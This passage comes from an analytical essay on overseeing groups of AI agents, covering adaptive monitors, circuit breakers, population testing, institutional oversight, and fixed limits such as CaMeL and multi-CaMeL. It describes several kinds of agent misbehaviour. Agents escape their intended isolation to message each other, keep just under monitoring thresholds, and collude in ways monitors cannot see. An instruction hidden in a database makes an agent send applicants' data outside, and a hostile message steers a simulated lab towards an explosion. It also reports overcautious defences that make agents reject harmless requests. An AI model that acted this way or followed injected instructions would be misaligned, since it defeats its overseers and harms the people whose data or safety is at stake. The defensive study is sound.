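Somebody therefore has to review the updates. One option is to keep a second baseline that moves only when a reviewer approves it, and to also raise an alarm when behaviour is more than 15 above that baseline. The drift then triggers an alarm on day 16, whatever the value of λ. After the legitimate jump, a reviewer who recognises the new task can end the false alarms on the first day by moving both baselines to the new level.

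The automatic baseline is still useful for catching sudden changes. If activity has settled 10 below the approved level and then rises by 20 overnight, it is only 10 above that level, which is too little to trigger an alarm against the approved baseline. The automatic baseline has followed the activity down, so activity is now 20 above it, which is enough to trigger an alarm.

Reviews make the privacy problem harder. The formula uses only today's measurement and yesterday's baseline, so a monitor could update itself and delete its logs every night. But a reviewer needs those logs to decide whether a change was harmful. Some harm also appears slowly, and Chan, Ezell and colleagues note that logs may have to outlast the agent for investigators to trace such harm.

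Reviewers could also keep some of the monitor's criteria secret. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to adjust their behaviour to stay just within fixed thresholds, so they recommend measures that change over time and that the agents can't see, as in a financial audit. But an honest operator who doesn't know why a monitor flagged its agent can't easily correct the agent or appeal. In the Cournot experiment, the sanctions may have worked partly because firms received advice. It would be fairer to publish what agents may not do and keep only the statistical triggers secret.

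### A response in proportion

An alarm may be false, so the first response should usually be mild and easy to reverse. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers with several levels. At the lowest level, software limits how often certain agents can act or charges them more for each transaction. At the highest, it pauses all non-essential activity. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest pausing an agent that makes an unusually large transaction until the user confirms it, as banks do with suspicious payments.

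| Response | What it needs | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow agents down | Control over how often they send messages or use tools | Urgent work misses its deadline |
| Isolate an agent | A reliable way to identify it and its sub-agents | Other agents have to take over its work |
| Roll back | A saved earlier state and actions that people can undo | Good work since that state disappears |
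| Stop the group | A switch that the agents can't control | People lose services they depend on |

Whether a monitor should respond automatically or wait for a person depends partly on how much time there is. Suppose one of forty agents picks up a false instruction, and every affected agent passes it to one more agent each minute. The number affected doubles every minute, so all forty have the instruction within six minutes. A person who needs ten minutes to understand the alarm would be too late. But if the monitor immediately slows all messages to a fifth of their normal rate, the number doubles only every five minutes, and just four agents are affected when the person is ready. The automatic response is justified if it does less damage than waiting would, even if the monitor has misidentified the cause.

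Rolling back can repair some of the damage done in the meantime. Gradient Institute recommends regular checkpoints, so that a long task can return to the last state known to be good. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes infrastructure for undoing or voiding agents' actions, such as mistaken payments, and for letting the people affected request a reversal.

Interventions can destabilise a group. Schroeder de Witt's edge-of-chaos argument included a general warning about this, but it can happen even in an ordinary system. Suppose ten agents split 100 tasks a minute equally, and each can handle 12. If the monitor isolates one agent, the other nine receive about 11 each and can cope. If it isolates a second, the remaining eight receive 12.5 each and begin to fall behind. Their delays look abnormal, so the monitor isolates more of them, and the whole group fails even if the first two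 alarms were false.

A limit on the monitor would prevent this. The operator could let the monitor isolate one agent automatically but require a person's approval for the next, or make it reduce the number of incoming tasks whenever it removes an agent. Either limit would be a static rule for the monitor rather than for the agents.

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop work it has passed on, so Tomašev and colleagues want systems to track every process an agent has started or delegated. They also call for a safe way to resume after a false alarm. If forty paused agents all restart at once with a backlog of requests, they could overload a shared server, as they did when their allowances renewed on the hour. Restarting them a few at a time would be safer.

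### Reviewers with enough time

The approved baseline creates work even when nothing is wrong. If harmless behaviour drifts by 1 a day, the monitor triggers a review every 16 days. With 200 such measures, reviewers face about 12 reviews a day, which take about four hours at 20 minutes each. They must also handle genuine alarms and the other approvals that agents request.

Groups of agents multiply these requests. Nguyen and colleagues describe how a single operation carried out by five agents can lead to five separate approval requests. A reviewer who receives too many begins to approve them without reading them, so the number of completed reviews is a poor measure of oversight. An operator could measure oversight better by occasionally including a known bad update and checking whether reviewers reject it.

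Some systems approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time. Nguyen and colleagues recommend rejecting it or passing it to someone else. Rejecting a baseline update is fairly safe because the old baseline stays in place and the alarms continue. Rejecting an urgent action, such as moving a patient's appointment, can itself cause harm, so someone who can answer has to be on duty.

The best way to save reviewers' time may be to give them fewer decisions to make. A new task might shift thirty measures at once, and if the monitor groups those changes, a reviewer can make one decision instead of thirty. Gradient Institute argues more generally that people can't keep up with agents case by case, and that oversight has to move towards operational guardrails and controls that scale with the system. Reviewers would then review changes to the monitor and unusual cases, and rely on automatic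 limits for the rest.

Reviewers may also need protection from the agents. Tomašev and colleagues call for trained and certified overseers, and for safeguards against agents that manipulate them or overload them with information. Reviewers shouldn't rely solely on explanations written by the agents they are reviewing.

### Monitors with different weaknesses

Language-model monitors can make the same mistakes as the agents they watch. Anderson argues that when one copy of a model misbehaves in some situation, other copies are likely to do the same. He therefore recommends that monitors always run on a different model from the agents, preferably one from a different model family. He says that using a different model is already usual, but using a different family is less common.

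The value of a second monitor depends on how often both miss the same harmful events. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10 per cent of them. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 per cent. But if they share a blind spot that covers 5 per cent of all harmful events, and their other mistakes are independent, both miss about 5.3 per cent. The second monitor also adds its own false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1 per cent of acceptable events, and these mistakes are independent, the two together flag nearly 2 per cent.

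Using a monitor from a different model family does not guarantee independence, because developers may train their models on much of the same text. The monitor's evidence also matters. Gradient Institute describes an experiment in which an agent invented a contact list and asked another agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that the list had existed and become corrupted, and all tried to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them there had never been a list. A monitor from another family might have made the same mistake if it had seen only the agents' messages and the file. A log showing when the file was created and what it contained at the time would have made the error much easier to spot.

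A developer that uses another company's model as a monitor might have to send confidential traces to a competitor, or settle for a weaker model that it can host itself. Tomašev and colleagues think weaker AI systems may be able to oversee stronger ones, but say this needs more research as the stronger systems improve.

Anderson doubts that adding another language-model grader will be enough. If harmful behaviour still earns agents a high reward in training, they may learn to hide it rather than stop. Developers therefore also need to change what they reward. Anderson leaves open whether bad ideas that spread among agents could reach the monitors that read their messages.

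### Tests on whole populations

Before a monitor goes into use, it should be tested on whole groups of agents, including groups that do something new and useful, and the test should count both missed harm and false alarms. Suppose two monitors each watch 1,000 runs, of which 20 are harmful and 100 are useful but unfamiliar, and neither monitor makes a mistake on the other 880.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
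|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs missed, out of 20 | 2 | 6 |
| Useful new runs blocked, out of 100 | 60 | 5 |

Monitor A catches more harm, but it blocks most of the new behaviour that the agents' owner wants. If a missed harmful run is H times as bad as a blocked useful one, A's mistakes total 2H + 60 and B's total 6H + 5, so A is better only if H is greater than 13.75. For agents that control a chemical plant, H is probably far higher. For agents that draft advertisements, B may be the better choice. A published detection rate alone would make A look better in both cases.

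An adaptive monitor needs a further test because an update may make it worse. Testers could put the same group through four changes of similar size: a harmful drift, a harmless drift, a harmful jump and a harmless jump. After each change, they would let the monitor and its reviewers update the baseline, then check whether the monitor still detects the harms it detected before. Monitors that use only the size and speed of a change would fail, since they can't accept the harmless changes without also accepting the harmful ones.

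Testers need many runs to rule out rare harm. If a harmful pattern never appears in n independent runs, they can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions used 120 episodes for each model, enough to rule out a rate above about 2.5 per cent if the pattern never appeared. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs of the whole group. At four hours each, that is 12,000 hours of running time, and the result would apply only to that mix of agents and tasks.

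The mix is a particular problem when agents come from different developers. Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote that no framework required or even enabled laboratories to test how their agents interact with other laboratories' agents. They propose neutral test environments and suggest that the International Telecommunication Union, the network of national AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could coordinate them. Tomašev and colleagues add that testing should continue after agents enter a market. They want people and specialised AI systems to keep attacking whole groups of agents to find weaknesses, and to be able to halt interactions while someone repairs a serious fault.

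### Who would run the monitor?

The answer depends largely on who controls the agents. Gradient Institute distinguishes three situations, which it calls singular governance, federated governance and open environments.

In the first, one organisation runs all the agents and can also run the monitor, read all the agents' records, change their permissions and stop them. This is the easiest case and probably the most common now. Gradient Institute found in its mid-2026 consultations that organisations rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, although agents working for different employees could still interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

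In the second situation, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment under common rules. The operator of an online marketplace, for example, can see every seller's prices and could suspend agents that seem to collude. But if it earns a commission on sales, it may profit from high prices. It would be better for an independent body to set the criteria and check the operator's decisions, even if the operator runs the software.

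In open environments, agents deal with strangers on the public internet and nobody is in charge. Organisations can restrict their own agents tightly or let them deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards, but the registries and reputation systems this would require are not yet widely established. Chan, Ezell and colleagues point out that cloud computing providers could notice very large deployments of agents, and that the services agents use can keep their own logs. Neither would see a small group running on someone's own hardware. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* leaves open who should respond to incidents involving such agents.

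Tomašev and colleagues make the most detailed institutional proposal. They worry that a network of specialised agents could collectively match a human's general abilities, even though no single agent does. They combine market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring and outside regulation because they assume these defences will mostly fail in different ways. Several independent bodies would have the authority to investigate and intervene. Governments would set public safety goals, and licensed private auditors and insurers would compete to check whether agents meet them. An insurer could charge more for a risky agent or refuse to cover it, and a refusal would keep the agent out of any market that requires insurance. Agents might also have to deposit money that they would lose if they caused harm through malice or negligence.

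These incentives could help, but they need a good monitor to work. An insurer can't price a risk without data on past losses, and there is little such data for groups of agents. Auditors who compete for clients also have a reason to be lenient, so someone has to check their work. Insurers mainly care about losses they have to pay for. If the law doesn't hold sellers liable when their pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement, buyers bear the loss and an insurer has no reason to object.

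Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a market of agents might be easier to govern than a single powerful AI system, because regulators can observe transactions between agents but can't easily observe a model's internal reasoning. This holds only if the agents interact through the market, and in the Hugging Face incident the agents built their own message board. Tomašev and colleagues propose to address this by separating the market from the open internet, but they acknowledge that every useful connection to the outside world weakens the separation. They also say that many of their measures don't yet exist in developed form, and they have not tested the measures together.

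Governments would have to provide some of the authority that voluntary arrangements lack. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that they support standards for agent identifiers and work with developers to study agents' behaviour, using methods that protect privacy where possible. A regulator could require the operator of a shared market to keep a monitor, so the government would not need to run one itself. The regulator could also give independent investigators access to the monitor's records and settle disputes about which behaviour counts as harmful.

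Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful company, or even a group of agents, could capture the infrastructure that enforces the rules, and then disable it or turn it against others. A central monitor that can see every agent, change its own criteria and stop whatever it flags would be an attractive target. Dividing these powers makes capture harder. For example, the operator could be allowed to slow agents down, while an outside body approves new baselines and long suspensions. But dividing powers also slows the response, and in the example of the false instruction, the monitor had less than six minutes.

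## What can fixed rules still guarantee, and where does detection stop working?

A fixed rule such as a spending limit applies from the first payment, whereas a monitor that needs an outside body's approval may act too late. Auditors can read fixed rules before deployment, test them on difficult cases and later trace which rule blocked an action. The rules always give the same result for the same action in the same circumstances, so people can plan their agents' work around them. Harmful behaviour that becomes common can gradually shift a learned baseline until it counts as normal, but it can't change a fixed rule.

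Some fixed rules also work without recognising harm. If a group of agents can spend only the $10,000 in one account, it can't lose more than $10,000, whether the cause is a fault, an attack or a strategy nobody has imagined. Such a limit doesn't sort events into harmful and harmless, so it avoids the base-rate problem that makes most alarms false. Default-deny rules, which block everything nobody has explicitly allowed, don't need to recognise harm either. Schroeder de Witt and co-authors describe how ordinary computer security has shifted towards such rules and away from removing malicious software after it arrives.

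A limit written for another purpose can also block an exploit. The hide-and-seek agents couldn't have ridden boxes if the simulation had let them propel themselves only while touching the ground. A designer might have added that restriction just to make the simulation more realistic.

A hard limit works only if the environment enforces it. OpenAI intended the agents in the Hugging Face incident to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages, so their isolation was never a hard limit.

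### How CaMeL works

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction an attacker hides in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Developers can train models to ignore such instructions or try to filter them out, but neither method is guaranteed to stop them all. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), restricts what a successful injection can do. It builds on a pattern Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one language model plans and another reads untrusted material.

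Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which an agent looks up Bob's email address in a chat channel and tells him about a meeting. CaMeL would handle it as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message. This model never sees what is in the channel.
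2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The quarantined model reads the channel's messages and returns Bob's address in a fixed format. It has no tools, so it can't act on any instructions it finds there.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tool, its inputs and their tags against policies. These are short functions that allow or deny the call and give a reason.

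If a message in the channel tells the agent to delete files, nothing happens, because no line of the program deletes files. But an attacker might get the quarantined model to return the wrong address, and the program would then write to the wrong person. A policy can prevent this by refusing any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source, but it would also refuse Bob's real address, which came from the same channel. The operator would have to accept the risk, give up the task or find a trusted way to confirm the address.

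The tags are essential. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent that has private notes and replies to an email. Without tags, an injection can make the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply, which the plan then sends. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, because the attacker hasn't added a step to the plan. With tags, the notes are marked as private, and so is any answer that the quarantined model bases on them, so the interpreter can refuse to send it.

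CaMeL's policies are static rules in the sense used here. The privileged model writes a new plan for each request, but it finishes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Untrusted content can then only determine which of the planned branches the agent takes.

CaMeL's policies judge one tool call at a time, so they have no natural way to express some requirements. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires its agent to resolve or escalate an incident ticket before finishing. Halting the agent wouldn't help, because the ticket would stay open. Their extension, CaMeLoT, therefore checks the plan before anything runs. It converts the plan into a finite set of states and searches all paths through them for a violation. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of the faulty path and can repair the plan. CaMeLoT treats a loop as if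 it could repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

### CaMeL with several agents

According to Schroeder de Witt and co-authors, CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. But Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL for a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave it to each of three agents and asked the group to summarise job applicants' details from a database and send the summary to a colleague. One agent read the database, a coordinating agent had the contents summarised, and a third sent the summary. The third agent also sent the details to an outside address, following an instruction the researchers had hidden in the database.

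The first two agents had correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted. But the coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the third agent, which trusted the whole request. All three agents followed CaMeL's rules, so this is another case of harm that local rules miss. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data and agents can include tool outputs in their requests to each other.

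The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, is a fixed rule for how agents communicate. Each request separates instructions from data. The receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instructions that depend on a tool's output. Data keeps its tags when it moves between agents.

The researchers tested this with five language models. They measured security with 949 attacks per model in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, and they measured lost work with 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment.

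| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks on GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks on GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fall in completed tasks, average of five models | – | 21.6 points | 24.8 points |
| Fall in completed tasks, two strongest models | – | 13.4 points | About 14 points |

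Most of the cost comes from CaMeL itself, and making it work across agents adds little. Nearly all the successful attacks were on two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5.5, CaMeL had a cost but no measurable benefit in these tests. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed, and note that participants in a large public competition found weaknesses in every frontier model tested. The argument for using CaMeL with such models therefore depends more on its guarantee than on these attack rates.

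Tasks failed mostly because an agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that learns something unexpected can add a step, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches that its plan already contains. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the equipment or dates in the request and returned data for something similar. The mismatch went undetected, and the coordinating agent's plan continued. CaMeL can also be slow. In the tests reported in *ToolFence* (2026), it took significantly longer than defences that only add a prompt or a filter.

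Agents that can't depart from a plan can't easily adopt a better method they discover while carrying it out, so CaMeL restricts both useful and harmful emergent behaviour.

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes requests from one other agent. If agents communicate as equals, share a memory or pass information in loops, there may be no clear point at which to separate instructions from data. The interpreter also has a known flaw in which a variable may keep its trusted tag even when untrusted data determines whether it changes. CaMeL controls only whose instructions shape an agent's plan, so it wouldn't have stopped the forty purchasing agents, whose instructions were all genuine.

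### Choosing among several answers

Fixed rules can also protect a group from some of its own members. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, consider a manager agent that gives several agents the same subtask and must choose one answer. Their rule, SecMAS, converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures how similar each pair is. It then chooses the answer most similar to a sufficiently large number of the others.

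The number of closest matches the rule averages can decide whether malicious answers win. In a simplified example, three of five agents are honest, and their answers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. The two malicious agents give identical answers, which have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0.3 to the honest ones. If the rule scored each answer only by its closest match, the malicious answers would win by 1 to 0.9. If it averages the two closest matches, the honest answers win by 0.9 to 0.65.

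Wang, Chen and Gong prove limits on how far malicious agents can move the chosen answer away from the correct one or towards one of their own. SecMAS also withstood every attack they tested, including ones adapted to it, while some attacks on existing rules always succeeded.

SecMAS assumes that most agents are honest and that honest agents give similar answers. If the agents all run on the same model and make the same mistake, SecMAS will select that mistake. It would also tend to reject a correct answer from the one agent that knew something the others didn't. Anthropic's hiring experiment suggests that groups already undervalue such information.

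### When harm looks like ordinary behaviour

Some harmful coordination may be indistinguishable from ordinary interaction to any observer. A monitor would then flag harmful and harmless events at the same rate. In Axelsson's formula, this means that d, the share of harmful events that the monitor catches, equals f, its false-positive rate, so

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × d) = b

where b is the base rate. An alarm would be no more likely to be correct than a random check. More training or a better baseline couldn't improve this, because there would be no difference to learn.

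Schroeder de Witt and co-authors describe a problem that may be possible but has not been commonly observed, and they leave its formal treatment to later work. Nobody knows how much real harm would be of this kind. They recommend limits on permissions, resources and shared state as well as detection because such harm may be possible.

Limits on permissions are the simplest example, because agents that can't open medical records can't leak them, however they coordinate. Resource limits should apply to the group's total, as with the purchasing agents. Shared state, such as a common memory or database, needs limits on who can change it. If the operator also keeps earlier versions, people can restore it after a harmful change.

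Losing money is easier to limit than losing secrets, because a single leaked record may do serious damage. Schroeder de Witt and co-authors point out that cancelling a stolen password prevents further misuse but doesn't make the password secret again. The important limit for information is therefore on who can read it in the first place.

Harm can sometimes be detected even when the messages behind it are indistinguishable from ordinary ones. Schroeder de Witt and co-authors also mention methods that look for the consequences of hidden coordination instead of the communication itself. For example, an observer who couldn't detect an agreement between sellers might still notice high prices, but by then the damage would have begun.

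### A chemistry facility with seven agents

Restrictions can also stop useful behaviour, and a test that counts only prevented harm won't show this. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both prevented harm and lost useful behaviour in a simulated chemistry facility run by seven language-model agents. The agents had different roles, such as managing the project or operating the laboratory robot, and worked together by message. After the agents had begun a legitimate project, the researchers sent one of them a hostile message intended to make the group cause an explosion. A run counted as safe if the laboratory didn't explode.

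The researchers compared four defences. Two were plain safety instructions in the agents' prompts, and two were "vaccines", false memories of having safely handled a hostile message about something else. One of each kind was passive, about refusing or being wary, and the other was active, which also involved acting to stop the message from spreading. They ran each defence 36 times on each of five OpenAI models, using 12 different hostile messages.

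In a second experiment, they gave agents requests that were unusual but harmless and recorded how often the agents complied.

| Defence | Runs that stayed safe | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety alone is an inadequate measure of a defence, because an agent that refused every request would score perfectly and be useless. On safety, the instructions did almost as well as the active vaccine, and the difference of about two percentage points could easily be due to chance. But the instructions also made agents reject between 39 and 48 per cent of harmless requests, compared with about 13 per cent without a defence. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, every run stayed safe under either kind of instruction,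 but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7 per cent to 26.1 per cent with passive instructions and 16.7 per cent with active ones.

The harmless-request measure is especially relevant to emergence because a new way of cooperating may begin with a request that looks odd to the agent receiving it. When the Minecraft agent proposed that both partners gather sugar cane, it was asking its partner to abandon the existing plan. A defence that makes agents suspicious of anything unusual would prevent some of this cooperation. However, Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that complying with odd requests isn't the same as collaborating well, and they didn't measure how much of the project the agents completed.

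The vaccines look promising, but the passive one improved safety so little that the gain might be due to chance. That vaccine made no difference with GPT-4o mini, where only half the runs stayed safe with or without it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers tested only simple attacks in one kind of workplace.

All four defences depend on the models' compliance, and even with the best defence, one run in ten ended in an explosion. Peigné and colleagues didn't test a hard limit, such as robot software that refuses to combine certain chemicals whatever the agents tell it to do. Such a limit would have prevented the reaction in this scenario without making the agents suspicious of each other, but it would protect only against dangerous combinations that somebody had listed.

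### Hard limits, monitoring or both?

Putting hard limits first means starting from the worst outcome and removing the agents' ability to cause it. This makes sense when a single failure would be disastrous and people know which actions could lead to it. However, agents can still do harm within the limits, and strict limits block useful work.

Putting monitoring first allows agents more freedom but relies on noticing trouble in time. It suits work in which mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, and in which the most useful behaviour is hard to predict. Gradient Institute warns that an error or a compromise can spread from another organisation's agents along a path that the deploying organisation can neither see nor control. Monitoring could miss this, but limits on the organisation's own agents would still apply.

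An example shows what each approach contributes. Suppose a failure will make a group of agents lose $100,000 unless something stops them. A monitor catches the problem nine times out of ten and stops the agents after they have lost $1,000. A hard limit stops them at $10,000.

| | Average loss | Loss if the monitor can't see the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | $10,900 | $100,000 |
| Hard limit only | $10,000 | $10,000 |
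| Both | $1,900 | $10,000 |

Because the monitor reduces the average loss, an operator might be tempted to relax the hard limit. With this monitor, a limit of $91,000 would give the same average loss as a limit of $10,000 without it, and would allow much more useful spending. But the hard limit determines the worst loss, which would then be $91,000, and harm that the monitor can't detect would cost almost as much as if there were no limit.

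A layered design uses both fixed rules and adaptive monitoring, but it has to specify which decisions each layer handles. That depends mainly on whether people can undo a mistake and whether the right decision changes from day to day.

| Decision | Layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether agents may do something irreversible, such as publishing personal data or deleting the only copy of a file | Fixed: forbid it or require a person's approval | An alarm afterwards is too late |
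| How much money, computing power and stock the group may use in total | Fixed | The limit holds even if nobody recognises the harm |
| Who may change the limits, the logs or the monitor | Fixed | Otherwise agents could remove the other protections |
| How to divide the total among the agents | Adaptive | Needs vary, and the operator can correct a poor division |
| Which unusual behaviour to slow down or refer to a person | Adaptive | Nobody can list it all in advance |
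| What counts as normal | Adaptive, with a reviewer's approval | Agents and tasks change |

For the forty purchasing agents, the fixed layer would keep their combined orders within the supplier's stock and require approval for large orders that can't be cancelled. The adaptive layer would detect that all forty had suddenly increased their orders, slow them down and check whether the sites needed more, which the stock limit can't determine.

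The fixed layer should also limit the monitor. Let C be the most that the group may ever spend in a day, F the least it needs for essential work, and a the limit that the monitor currently recommends. The system then applies

limit = max(F, min(C, a)), where F ≤ C

Suppose C is $10,000 and F is $2,000. If the monitor mistakenly recommends a limit of $50,000, the agents still can't spend more than $10,000. If a false alarm makes it recommend $500, they can still spend $2,000, so essential work continues. The monitor can adjust the limit between those amounts at any time.

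C and F should be fixed in the sense that neither the agents nor the monitor can change them while the system is running. People should still review them when the agents' work changes, or the limits will go out of date like any other static rule.
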